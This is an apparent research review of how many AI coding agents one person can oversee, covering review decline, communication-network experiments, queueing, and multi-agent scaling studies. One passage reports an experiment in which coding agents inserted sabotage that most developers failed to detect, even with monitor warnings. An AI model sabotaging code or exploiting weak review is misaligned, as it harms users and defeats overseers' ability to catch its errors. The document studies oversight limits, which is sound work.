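People did most of their checking at the end, and Dhanorkar and colleagues identify four shortcuts they used. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed the code, the agent's explanations or its summary of changes. They also trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. One developer, who had shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, had read every line and said the code "looked legit".

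These shortcuts save a lot of time, and Dhanorkar and colleagues regard them as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. But they fail in predictable ways. An agent can depart from its plan, and tests catch only the faults that someone thought to test for. If the agent also wrote the tests, its code and tests may share the same misunderstanding of the task.

How thoroughly developers checked code depended on what it was for. One read and approved every line when the code was part of a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. The first can oversee far fewer agents than the second, even if both are equally skilled and use the same agents. The number of agents per person therefore means little unless we also know how thoroughly that person checks the work. Repairs add to the checking, because an agent that fixes one mistake may change other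 parts of the code, and several developers felt they had to review everything again.

### What happened to review when output doubled

The best long-term evidence on review comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before the company merges it into the shared code.

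The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company was labelling about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers grew only by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

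Human review did not keep up with the growth in pull requests. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, and the share that humans approved without a comment stayed at around 50 per cent. Because the total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, the number with a human comment still rose by roughly two thirds (3.1 × 21/39 = 1.67), not much more than the number of reviewers did. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment about doubled.

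The company's usual quality measures changed little. The merge rate (the share of pull requests that end up in the shared code) fell from 91 to 85 per cent, and the revert rate (the share that undo an earlier change) fell slightly. Neither figure shows that review still worked, because a merge can follow from a careful review that found nothing wrong or from a hurried click on "approve". Late in the period, the company also began to let some changes through on AI review and automatic approval.

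Reverts are more informative, because they should increase if bad changes quickly break something. But a revert happens only if somebody notices the fault and undoes the change instead of patching it. A security hole that nobody has found produces no revert, and neither does code that works today but will be hard to change next year. The revert rate can also fall while the number of reverts rises. Reverts per developer had risen 1.4-fold by April 2026, while all pull requests per developer had risen 1.8-fold, according to estimates by He and colleagues. They also looked for bug fixes in the weeks after an AI-authored change and found no unusual increase, though they couldn't link the fixes to particular files. They conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, but they cannot rule out slower damage.

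He and colleagues counted pull requests per reviewer, so their study doesn't establish how many agents one person can oversee. They found that one company doubled its output per developer while the share of work that received any human comment fell. The company was an unusually favourable case because it had no limits on spending for AI tools and many new code repositories.

Public code shows a similar pattern, with some exceptions. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. Among contributors it calls "fleet operators", apparently people with many agents, the share of pull requests reviewed by another person fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. In repositories active throughout, the share fell only to a median of 40 per cent, so part of the drop came from changes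 in which projects were in the data. Across all contributors, AI-written pull requests were typically about 8 percentage points less likely than others to get a human review, but weighting the figures by contributor removed this gap.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79 per cent of the merged open-source pull requests that people made with AI received no recorded review or comment from anyone else. The contributors may have checked the code themselves.

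On the other hand, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that pull requests from four of the five agents it examined drew more comments on average than human ones, even though projects merged the agents' requests faster. A study by He and colleagues likewise found about 9 per cent more human comments on AI-authored requests, after controlling for author, month and size. These findings are compatible with an overall decline in review, because reviewers facing so many changes can give an individual AI-written change more attention than a human one and still let a growing share through without comment.

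### Why checking suffers

Even one agent writes too fast for a person to read everything as it is written. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents produced 34 to 47 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, while an adult reads about 5.3. While it is writing, one agent therefore produces text six to nine times as fast as an adult reads, and three agents writing at once produce it about 19 to 27 times as fast.

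Suppose the engineer at the ticket company has three agents that together produce 30 changes a day, and she has just enough time to read 30 properly. One change in ten contains a serious error, and she catches four fifths of the errors in what she reads. Of the day's three errors, she catches 2.4 on average and misses 0.6. She then doubles the number of agents to six and merges all 60 changes, but still has time to read only 30. She still catches 2.4 errors, but there are now six, so she misses 3.6, which is six times as many as before for twice the output.

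This assumes she reads as well with six agents as with three, which is optimistic. If she saves time by not recalling what each agent was doing and why, she may still see that a function looks tidy but miss that it solves the wrong problem. She also didn't write the code, which several of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees said made even simple changes harder to understand.

Engineers have more reason to skip checks when their agents are usually right. If an engineer has checked thirty changes in a row and found nothing wrong, the next check will probably find nothing either, while answering an agent that has stopped to ask a question gets work moving again at once. With one agent, she might as well read its changes while she waits, but with six, another agent nearly always needs her help, so nearly every check delays other work. He et al. point to older research on automation, which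 warns that people rely on it too heavily when they can't keep up with what they supervise.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research finding that people tend to accept automated suggestions even when they are wrong, become less vigilant when a system seldom needs them, and stop paying close attention when they must approve one action after another. They also argue that overseeing agents gradually erodes the skills that oversight requires, because people get less practice at the work itself. This is a position paper, and much of the research it draws on concerns other uses of AI, such as writing essays with a chatbot. It makes a decline in skill plausible for people who run many coding agents, but it doesn't show how fast or how large that decline would be.

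Long and colleagues describe an experiment by Ye and co-authors in which more than 100 developers worked with coding agents that inserted sabotage into the code. 94 per cent of the developers failed to detect it. When a monitor gave explicit warnings, 56 per cent still accepted the malicious code. The most common reason developers missed the sabotage was that they had hardly reviewed the code. People may do better with ordinary mistakes, since sabotage can come with a plausible cover story, but a developer who barely looks at the code will miss ordinary mistakes too.

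### The "brain fry" survey

Some news reports suggest a sharper limit, at three. They are based on a survey described in *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026), a Harvard Business Review article by Julie Bedard, Matthew Kropp and colleagues at the consulting firm BCG. "Brain fry" is the article's term for mental fatigue from using AI tools too much or monitoring them constantly. The survey covered 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies, 41 per cent of them in leadership roles, and took place in January 2026, according to Search Engine Journal.

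According to Fortune (2026), workers in the survey reported higher productivity when they used up to three AI tools, but much lower productivity with four or more. This threshold counts tools rather than agents, so an engineer with twelve coding agents may be using one tool, while a colleague with a chatbot, a translator, an image generator and a program that takes meeting minutes is using four. The number three also came up in the interviews with developers, but this is probably a coincidence.

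The workers also judged their own productivity, and those with four tools may have had different jobs from those with two. Work that was already fragmented could explain both the number of tools and the poor ratings. The survey is better evidence that the strain exists. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14 per cent of those who used AI said they had experienced brain fry, and that people who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk. The researchers also linked it to more employee errors, which matters when the employee's job is to catch an agent's mistakes.

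### Claims of twenty agents or more

Some people say they run far more agents than this, and they may well be right. The engineering manager with 20 cloud sessions used them for small, isolated issues. If such a session needs no answers along the way and ends with a proposed change, it can wait for hours without harm. The manager can then work through the 20 results later instead of attending to 20 agents at once. Reviewing them properly, at 15 minutes each, would take five hours, while glancing at the test results might take half an hour. Long and colleagues don't report which the manager did, or how many of the 20 changes turned out to be good.

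Company claims are similarly hard to judge. Long and colleagues cite a report by Cursor, which sells a coding tool, that one engineer used a fleet of agents to shorten an 18-month migration. A migration can suit a fleet well because it often consists of similar pieces that can each be tested against the old system. As Long and colleagues report it, the claim covers speed but not who checked the pieces or what they found.

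For coding tasks that take some back and forth, the evidence supports a working range of two to four agents per person, with experienced users occasionally reaching five to eight. Twenty is believable for small, independent jobs that tests can check, though that figure rests on one person's account. These figures reflect how many agents people have managed to run, mostly at one company in the summer of 2026, and better agents or tools could soon raise them. None of these studies establishes a general limit. To find a limit for oversight, researchers would have to give people different numbers of agents, plant known errors in the work, and count how many errors people catch.

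## What happens when everything must pass through one overseer?

If the engineer's twelve agents can reach each other only through her, an agent with a question has to wait whenever she is busy, and it learns only what she passes on about the other agents' work. But she also sees all the work, so she can catch a mistake before other agents build on it. Psychologists began to measure the effects of such arrangements around 1950, using groups of five students who passed notes.

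### Experiments with five people

Alex Bavelas, a psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described groups as points, with a line joining any two people who can communicate. The fewer steps separate a person from everyone else, the more central that person is. *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance* (Leavitt, 1949) tested whether the shape of the network changes how well a group works. The better-known journal article followed in 1951.

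Leavitt seated 100 MIT undergraduates in groups of five around a table with partitions, so that they could communicate only by passing notes through slots. He created four networks by closing some of the slots. In the circle, each person could write to two neighbours. In the chain, the five formed a line. In the Y, one person could write to three others, one of whom was the only link to the fifth. In the wheel, four people could write only to the fifth, who was the hub.

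Each person had a card with five of six possible symbols. Every card lacked a different symbol, so only one symbol appeared on all five cards. The group had to find it, and a trial ended when all five people had flipped a switch to show their answer. Five groups worked in each network, and each group did 15 trials.

In any of these networks, the task takes at least eight notes, four to bring the information to one person and four to send out the answer. In theory, the wheel is slower than a perfectly coordinated circle. If every note takes equally long to write, the wheel needs five steps, one for the four outer people to write to the hub at the same time and four for the hub to write the answers one after another. The circle needs only three steps, though it uses 14 notes.

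| Average | Circle | Chain | Y | Wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest correct trial (seconds) | 50.4 | 53.2 | 35.4 | 32.0 |
| Fewest notes in a correct trial | 19.6 | 11.2 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Errors in all 15 trials | 16.6 | 9.8 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Errors in the last eight trials | 7.6 | 2.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Enjoyment of own job (0 to 100) | 65.6 | 62.3 | 58.4 | 46.7 |

The wheel did well because its members had little to work out. By the fourth or fifth trial, they had usually settled into sending everything to the hub and waiting for the answer. The circle groups never settled on a system and mostly sent notes until someone had the answer. The difference in speed is less certain than the table suggests. Times varied so much that Leavitt didn't think he had really tested speed, and only the groups' fastest trials differed clearly between wheel and circle.

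The wheel's total of 9.8 errors comes largely from one group. The person at its hub thought the symbols that others sent were finished answers and passed them on. The four outer people had nobody else to ask, and the group took several trials to clear up the misunderstanding. In a circle, a person who receives a wrong answer from one neighbour may hear something different from the other. The circle groups made the most errors, but they corrected 61 per cent of them before the trial ended.

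*The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance* (1955), by Harold Guetzkow and Herbert Simon, concludes that a communication network affects a group's performance mainly by making it easier or harder for the group to organise itself. Groups with more open networks could work about as fast as a wheel, in which all messages pass through one central member, once they had agreed who would do what, but many took a long time to agree.

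More practice doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Some Effects of Prolonged Experience in Communication Nets*, Shaw and Rothschild (1956) had groups work in the same network for several days. When all members could write to each other, most groups kept sending everything to everyone instead of choosing a hub. Groups in a partly connected network appeared completely disorganised.

In the symbol task, the hub only has to read four short notes, compare them and write four answers. When Marvin Shaw gave groups more complex problems, such as multi-step arithmetic, the result tended to reverse, and the more open networks finished sooner. He attributed this to what he called saturation. The hub has to take in everyone's information, answer questions and relay messages as well as solve the problem, while the others have little to do but wait.

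An engineer's load grows in the same way when her agents' work overlaps. If each of her twelve agents sends one report and gets one reply, she handles 24 messages. If agent 4 also has to ask agent 9 about the price file, that takes two messages if they talk directly, but four if she relays the question and the answer. If all 66 pairs need one such relayed exchange, she handles 264 messages.

### Can a person handle two things at once?

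The person at the hub of a wheel network can read only one note at a time, but might be able to think about two. Psychologists have used much shorter tasks to test whether people can do this kind of thinking in parallel. A volunteer hears a tone and presses a key to show whether it was high or low. A fraction of a second after the tone, a letter appears, and the volunteer has to name it. The sooner the letter follows the tone, the longer the volunteer takes to name it.

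In 1952 Alan Welford explained delays in responding to a second signal by proposing that the mind has a single channel, which handles one signal at a time. Harold Pashler later located the bottleneck in choosing a response. On his account, people who are still choosing a response to a tone can perceive a letter, but can't yet choose a response to it.

Suppose perceiving a signal takes 100 milliseconds and choosing a response takes another 200, so the volunteer has chosen a response to the tone after 300 milliseconds. If the letter appears 50 milliseconds after the tone, the volunteer has perceived it at 150 milliseconds but can't start choosing a response to it for another 150. If the letter appears 100 milliseconds after the tone, the wait is only 100 milliseconds. Within this range, every millisecond taken off the gap between the tone and the letter adds a millisecond to the wait.

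A rival theory is that people divide a limited capacity between the two decisions, so that both proceed at once but more slowly. The response to the tone should then also slow down when the letter follows closely, which we wouldn't expect from a strict single channel. The theories are hard to tell apart in practice because a single channel is the extreme case of sharing, in which the first decision gets all the capacity.

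Which theory is right matters little to an engineer. If two agents each need 4 minutes of her time and she helps them in turn, they are ready after 4 and 8 minutes, an average of 6. If she could divide her attention evenly between them, both would be ready after 8. Dividing her attention would let her handle more agents only if she got more done in total that way.

The millisecond results also apply only loosely to decisions that take minutes. A delay of 150 milliseconds is trivial in a 4-minute request, and the engineer can do things that a volunteer has no time for, such as taking notes, switching back and forth or putting off a decision. She is limited because reading code and working out an answer take minutes that she can't spend on another agent, and the queue model requires only this limit. An AI orchestrator's single channel is partly a design decision, because a developer can run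 several copies of the orchestrator in parallel, though the copies then have to share information.

### When many agents need help at once

In the queue model, agents also run into trouble independently of each other. Suppose an overseer has 40 agents, each of which works for 79 minutes on average and then needs 1 minute of her time. Her fan-out is (79 + 1)/1 = 80, so with 40 agents she is busy about half the time. In the model, a stopped agent waits less than a minute for help on average.

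Then a password that all 40 agents use expires, and they all stop at once. If she helps them one at a time, the first waits 0 minutes, the second 1 minute and the last 39. The average wait is 19.5 minutes, more than 20 times the usual wait, even though she has far fewer agents than her fan-out allows. A second overseer would cut the longest wait to 19 minutes, but on a normal day each overseer would be idle about three quarters of the time.

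She could avoid nearly all of this by noticing that the 40 requests have the same cause. Renewing the password might take her a minute and get every agent working again. But if she sees the requests one by one, she may answer several before she recognises the pattern. Giving all 40 agents the same answer is also risky, because a wrong answer would misdirect them all.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they occasionally send remote staff a request to confirm the safest choice. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for a response that they added to the congestion. Waymo temporarily paused its service in the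 area and directed cars to pull over.

A whole team answers these requests, so this was not strictly a single channel. Waymo doesn't disclose how many requests came in, how many people answered them or how long the cars waited. But it confirms that a procedure that had worked in smaller outages fell behind when many cars needed help for the same reason. Its main technical remedy was to give the cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross such junctions more decisively. That reduces requests during an outage, when a larger staff would otherwise be most useful.

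Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the aircraft and maze studies of robot operators, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the incident shows a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance.

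Some of the stalled robotaxis were also blocking each other. A commentary from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School notes that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is hard if remote staff treat each car as independent. Coding agents can block each other too. If seven agents are waiting for agent 4 to finish a file, an overseer who answers questions in order of arrival could end up helping all seven before agent 4.

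### Waiting for the slowest agent

An overseer can also delay its workers even when the overseer is idle. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the system behind Claude's Research feature as of June 2025. A lead agent plans how to answer the user's question, starts three to five workers to search in parallel, waits for the whole set to finish, and then decides whether more research is needed. During the wait, the lead agent can't redirect a worker that has gone off course, the workers can't coordinate with each other, and a single slow search can block the whole system.

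Such waits get longer as the team grows. Suppose each worker takes 5 minutes nine times out of ten and 20 minutes otherwise, which is 6.5 minutes on average. With five workers, the chance that at least one is slow is 1 − 0.9^5 = 41 per cent, so the lead agent waits an average of 5 + 0.41 × 15 = 11.1 minutes. With ten workers, the chance rises to 65 per cent and the average wait to 14.8 minutes.

Anthropic accepted the delay because it made the workers easier to coordinate. Starting new work as each result came in would save time, but the lead agent would have to reconcile results from workers that had started with different information, and errors could spread between workers.

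Despite the waiting, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as workers outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent on Anthropic's internal test of research questions. Such teams use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent uses about four times as many. On a separate web-browsing test, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80 per cent of the differences in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore come from searching more rather than from how the lead agent organised the search.

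The agent teams that Anthropic has since added to Claude Code avoid some of this waiting, because sessions don't have to go through the lead. But the lead doesn't see every exchange, so it may miss a misunderstanding between two sessions.

### What gets lost on the way

A single channel limits how much information gets through as well as how fast. An agent that writes 40 tokens per second for 20 minutes produces 48,000 tokens. The engineer can read about 1,300 of them in a 4-minute interaction, or less than 3 per cent, at the reading speed of 5.3 tokens per second that Long and colleagues cite. Most of the rest may not matter to her, but she depends on the agent to select what does, and its report can mislead her even if every sentence in it is true.

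AI orchestrators read much faster than people, but they have limits too. The lead agent in Anthropic's system saves its plan to a separate memory because the system cuts off any working text beyond 200,000 tokens. Five workers that each wrote 48,000 tokens would exceed this limit if they returned their full output. The workers therefore condense their findings first. Anthropic considers this a strength, because each worker can explore a topic in depth without filling up the lead agent's context. However, a worker may leave out a detail that seems unimportant to its own task but would have changed the lead agent's plan.

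Information also gets lost on the way down. In early versions, the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker looked into the 2021 shortage of chips for cars, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Anthropic then taught the lead agent to give every worker an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Better instructions take longer to write, so an overseer who wants to lose less information has to accept more delay.

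W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described a more general limit in 1956. His law of requisite variety concerns the number of different responses that a controller needs to keep results within bounds. Suppose a coding agent can go wrong in 12 ways, and the engineer has three responses: she can let it continue, restart it or give its task to another agent. If no single response leads to the same result for two different problems, then

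number of different results ≥ number of problems / number of responses = 12 / 3 = 4

She can't get the one result she wants every time, however well she chooses, because that would take at least 12 responses.

An overseer can satisfy the law without being as complex as everything it oversees, because one response often solves many kinds of problem. For example, restoring yesterday's version of the code undoes most kinds of damage, and the calculation above doesn't apply in such cases. The engineer also needs no response to problems that agents solve themselves or that don't affect the goal. The law doesn't set a maximum span of control either, since it is about the number of kinds of problem rather than the number of agents. The 40 agents with the expired password all had the same problem and still formed a long queue.

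Ashby also argued that the information a controller receives limits how well it can control. If an agent's status light shows only "working" or "stopped", the engineer can distinguish only two situations from it, even if she has 20 good responses available. Giving her more responses makes no difference unless she also learns more about what went wrong.

### Catching errors at the hub

The main argument for sending everything through one overseer is that it has a chance to catch each error. Suppose an orchestrator splits a job into 10 subtasks, each with a 5 per cent chance of coming back wrong, and one wrong subtask spoils the whole job. If nobody checks the subtasks, the job succeeds only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95^10).

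If the orchestrator catches and corrects 80 per cent of the errors, each part still has a 0.05 × 0.2 = 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and the job fails 1 − 0.99^10 = 10 per cent of the time. If overload halves the catch rate to 40 per cent, each part is wrong 3 per cent of the time and the job fails 26 per cent of the time.

| | Each part still wrong | Job with 10 parts fails | Job with 20 parts fails |
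|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 5% | 40% | 64% |
| Orchestrator catches 80% of errors | 1% | 10% | 18% |
| Orchestrator catches 40% of errors | 3% | 26% | 46% |

Even an overloaded orchestrator is better than none in this example. The danger is in adding subtasks and assuming that checking will stay as good. Someone who doubles the job from 10 parts to 20 might expect the failure rate to rise from 10 to 18 per cent, but if the extra work halves the catch rate, it rises to 46 per cent. An orchestrator that checks half the parts as carefully as before and lets the rest through unread fails about as often as one that checks every part half as well. With 10 parts, its failure rate is 1 − 0.99^5 × 0.95^5 = 26 per cent.

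The orchestrator can also make its own mistakes, like the hub in Leavitt's experiment who drew wrong answers from the information. If it has a 5 per cent chance of spoiling the job when it combines the parts, the failure rate with good checking rises from 10 to 14 per cent. Thorough checking can be too slow, as Cursor found with an "integrator" agent that reviewed and combined the work of its coding agents.

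The example also treats errors as independent. If all the workers misread the goal in the same way, all 10 parts will be wrong, and an orchestrator that understands the goal might notice the problem after checking just one. But if the orchestrator runs on the same model as the workers, it may misread the goal in the same way and catch none of the errors.

### Agent teams with and without a hub

The most extensive test of these ideas with AI agents is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026), by researchers at Google and MIT. They compared five arrangements. The first was a single agent. In the second, independent workers did the task separately and the system joined their outputs without comparing them. In centralised teams, workers communicated only with an orchestrator, which assigned and checked their work. In decentralised teams, agents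 of equal standing debated with each other. Hybrid teams had an orchestrator but also allowed some direct messages between workers.

They tested these five arrangements with nine models on four kinds of task and with eight models on two more, for a total of 260 configurations. Prompts and tools were the same throughout, and each team had three workers. The last two columns of the table show the percentage by which a team's success rate was above or below a single agent's. For example, the gain of 80.8 per cent in financial analysis means that the success rate rose from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent.

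| Task | Single agent's success rate | Independent workers | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks, such as email and calendars | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

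Centralised teams did better than independent workers on five of the six tasks, so teams usually benefited from having an orchestrator. But across all the tasks, centralised teams succeeded 46.3 per cent of the time, compared with 46.6 per cent for a single agent. Decentralised teams did slightly better than both, at 47.7 per cent, which suggests that having agents check each other can work about as well as having an orchestrator check them.

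Whether a team helped depended largely on whether the task could be divided. In financial analysis, one worker could look at news and regulation, a second at company filings and a third at operations, and the orchestrator could combine their findings. In the Minecraft task, each step depends on the one before. A single agent took three turns to look up the recipe for a wall, place the materials and craft it. A centralised team gave the recipe to one worker, had another check which materials were available, and left the crafting to a third. Only the third did anything necessary, and the messages used up effort the agents needed for planning.

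Kim and colleagues meant to give every arrangement the same computing budget, but the budgets seem to have matched only loosely. A single agent could take at most 10 steps, while the three workers in a centralised team could take up to 45 between them (three steps each in up to five rounds). On average, a single agent took 7.2 turns and a centralised team took 27.7, which is the 285 per cent overhead that the paper reports. It also reports about three times as many successes per token for single agents. Centralised teams therefore probably used more computing than single agents, but they did no better on average.

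### How much did the hub reduce errors?

Kim and colleagues measured errors in two ways, with very different results. One of them, trace-level error amplification, uses the tokens in each run's record to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. A single agent scores 1.0 by definition, centralised teams 4.4, hybrid teams 5.1, decentralised teams 7.8 and independent workers 17.2. The last figure does not mean that independent workers gave 17 times as many wrong answers as a single agent, which would be impossible because a single agent already failed on more than half the tasks.

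Task-level error amplification is closer to what a user cares about. It divides the share of tasks that a team fails by the share that a single agent fails:

centralised teams: (1 − 0.463) / (1 − 0.466) = 1.01

independent workers: (1 − 0.370) / (1 − 0.466) = 1.18

The paper reports this measure as roughly 1.1 to 1.3, but its overall success rates give about 1.0 for centralised teams. By this measure, having an orchestrator reduced failures by about 15 per cent compared with independent workers, which is a real benefit but far smaller than the drop from 17.2 to 4.4 suggests. The trace-level measure also didn't help predict success once the paper's statistical model accounted for the other coordination measures.

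The orchestrator seems to have been good at catching some kinds of error. The rate of self-contradiction was 9.1 per cent in centralised teams and 12.3 to 18.7 per cent for single agents. The rate of failing to take account of something the agent had already established was 8.3 per cent in centralised teams and 15.8 to 25.2 per cent for single agents. The second result goes against the idea that a hub must lose content, at least in a team of three. Hybrid teams, where workers also messaged each other, took the most turns and had a coordination failure rate of 12.4 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent for centralised teams.

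### What the scaling study can predict

Kim and colleagues also built an equation to predict how well an arrangement would perform. On configurations not used to fit it, the equation explained about 37 per cent of the variation in success rates (R-squared = 0.373). An equation using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained about 36 per cent (R-squared = 0.360), so the detailed measures of coordination added very little.

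The equation correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87 per cent of the configurations not used to fit it. It did worse on web research with three newer models. It predicted that hybrid teams would do best with each model, but another arrangement did better every time.

The paper also claims that extra agents stop helping once a single agent can solve about 45 per cent of the tasks. It calls this its most robust finding, but the evidence is mixed. The threshold gave the right prediction for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task in software repair and command-line work. But when the researchers accounted for results on the same kind of task not being independent, the term for the shrinking benefit of extra agents was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105). The term that remained significant shows only that success rates are higher on tasks where a single agent does well.

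For team size, they tested up to nine agents with two Google models. The weaker one, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best with seven agents. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, centralised teams gained less and less beyond five. They also fitted a formula for the total number of turns that n agents take:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

This gives about 24 turns for three agents, 69 for six and 157 for ten, or 8, 11 and 16 turns per agent. Kim and colleagues conclude that under a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning once there are more than three or four. But the formula is based on averages from small teams, so the figures for six and ten are extrapolations. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, which doesn't fit a hard limit of three or four.

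A more capable orchestrator helped slightly less than more capable workers. In web research, Claude Sonnet 4.5 as orchestrator with the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet as workers solved 37 per cent of the tasks, while the reverse arrangement solved 42 per cent. Teams of OpenAI models solved 19 per cent with the stronger model as orchestrator and 21 per cent with it as workers, and teams of Google models solved 18 and 23 per cent. These differences are small, but they don't suggest that the orchestrator's ability limited the teams.

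The strongest of the nine models in the main comparison were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. Companies have since released much better ones, so some of the results may already be out of date. Centralised teams showed no gain over single agents at web research with the original nine models, but they did better with the three newer ones. The success rate rose from 45 to 48 per cent with GPT-5.2, from 36 to 44 per cent with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and from 34 to 48 per cent with Gemini 3.0 Flash.

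## How should layers of overseers be arranged?

An engineer who can handle only a few agents directly can still run 1,000 by putting other overseers, human or AI, between herself and the workers. The number of layers needed depends on how many agents each overseer directs. Simon (1946) pointed out in *The Proverbs of Administration* that the standard advice on this was contradictory. Management writers recommended narrow spans, while analysts who simplified procedures recommended few levels between top and bottom, but for a given number of workers, narrower spans require more levels.

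Simon illustrates this with two proposals for a small health department. One complains that all eleven employees report directly to the health officer, who spends too much time on details such as clinic treatments. It recommends appointing a chief inspector and a head nurse to supervise the others. The other proposal complains about exactly such a layer, because matters wait for approval, go through review twice and keep the best-trained staff busy with administration. It recommends abolishing the two posts. Both sound reasonable, and the principles don't tell us which is right. Simon adds that advocates of narrow spans had suggested three, five and even eleven subordinates without explaining how they chose the number. (Graicunas's formula doesn't supply one either, since he put the limit in himself.)

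### What each extra layer costs

Suppose the engineer has 1,000 workers and every overseer has a span of 5. Then 200 overseers direct the workers, 40 direct those 200, eight direct the 40, two direct the eight, and the engineer directs the two. Counting the engineer, that makes 251 overseers in five layers. With a span of 10, the total is 111 overseers in three layers, and with a span of 32, it is 33 in two.

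| Span | Overseers | Layers | Share of her instruction that reaches workers | Time until she has answered one question | Time until she has read reports on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 251 | 5 | 59% | 20 minutes | 84 minutes |
| 10 | 111 | 3 | 73% | 12 minutes | 120 minutes |
| 32 | 33 | 2 | 81% | 8 minutes | 256 minutes |

In the fourth column, each link preserves an illustrative 90 per cent of the intended instruction, so five links preserve 0.9^5 = 59 per cent. The fifth column gives the time for a single question to reach the top if it takes 4 minutes at each layer and nobody is busy. In the last column, each overseer spends 4 minutes reading each direct subordinate's report, then sends one report of the same length to the next layer.

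Wide spans need fewer overseers, preserve more of an instruction as it is passed down, and get a single question to the top sooner. But they are slow when the top overseer needs information about every agent, because each overseer has so much to read.

The share preserved per link probably wouldn't be 90 per cent in all three rows, either. An overseer with five subordinates has more time for each one than an overseer with 32. If the narrow spans raised the share to about 94 per cent, five layers would preserve as much as three layers do at 90 per cent. To match two layers at 90 per cent, the share would have to rise to about 96 per cent.

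Simon's main worry about deep hierarchies was red tape. When two people need to settle something, the matter has to go up to a superior they share and come back down as orders. In the tree with a span of 10, about nine out of ten pairs of workers share no overseer below the engineer, so if workers needed to coordinate with others at random, about nine out of ten matters would go up to her. She can avoid this by putting agents whose work overlaps under the same overseer. If the ten agents that work on the pricing code share an overseer, it can settle most of their conflicts, and the number of layers above it hardly matters.

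### How much gets lost between layers

In 1967, the economist Oliver Williamson based a theory of firm size on this kind of loss. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) describes his model and quotes his reasoning. Williamson defined control as the share of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. He drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed on stories or pictures one after another. In one of them, eighteen people each copied the previous person's drawing of an owl, and the last drawing was a recognisable cat.

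Williamson assumed that losses accumulate across layers and that no layer makes up for what an earlier one lost. If a is the share preserved at each link and there are d layers of overseers, then

control at the bottom = a^d

Adding a layer multiplies the number of workers by the span but multiplies useful output by only a times the span. Suppose a is 0.9 and a perfectly directed worker is worth twice what it costs, including its share of the cost of its overseers. With six layers, 53 per cent of each worker's effort serves the goal, so the worker still pays for itself. With seven, only 48 per cent does, and the organisation loses money. Williamson concluded that this loss of useful effort limits how large a firm can grow. AI workers that cost very little would raise the limit, provided that misdirected work does no damage.

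The person at the top also loses some detail by being further from the work. A chief executive who is already fully occupied can take in information about a new division only by taking in less about the old ones. The same is true of the engineer, and it would be true even if every layer passed on its messages perfectly.

For AI agents, the weakest assumption is that nothing restores what an earlier layer lost. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn defend it against two other economists, Marris and Mueller, by arguing that monitoring cannot make a copy more faithful than its original. That is true of Bartlett's owl, because the eighteenth person never saw the first drawing. But the engineer can put her goal in a file that every agent reads, so each overseer can compare its orders with the original. If these comparisons repair four fifths of the loss at each link, each link preserves 98 per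 cent. Then 90 per cent survives five layers and 96 per cent survives two, a gap of 6 percentage points instead of 22. Overseers can still make mistakes when they turn the goal into tasks, and the file doesn't help if the goal is vague.

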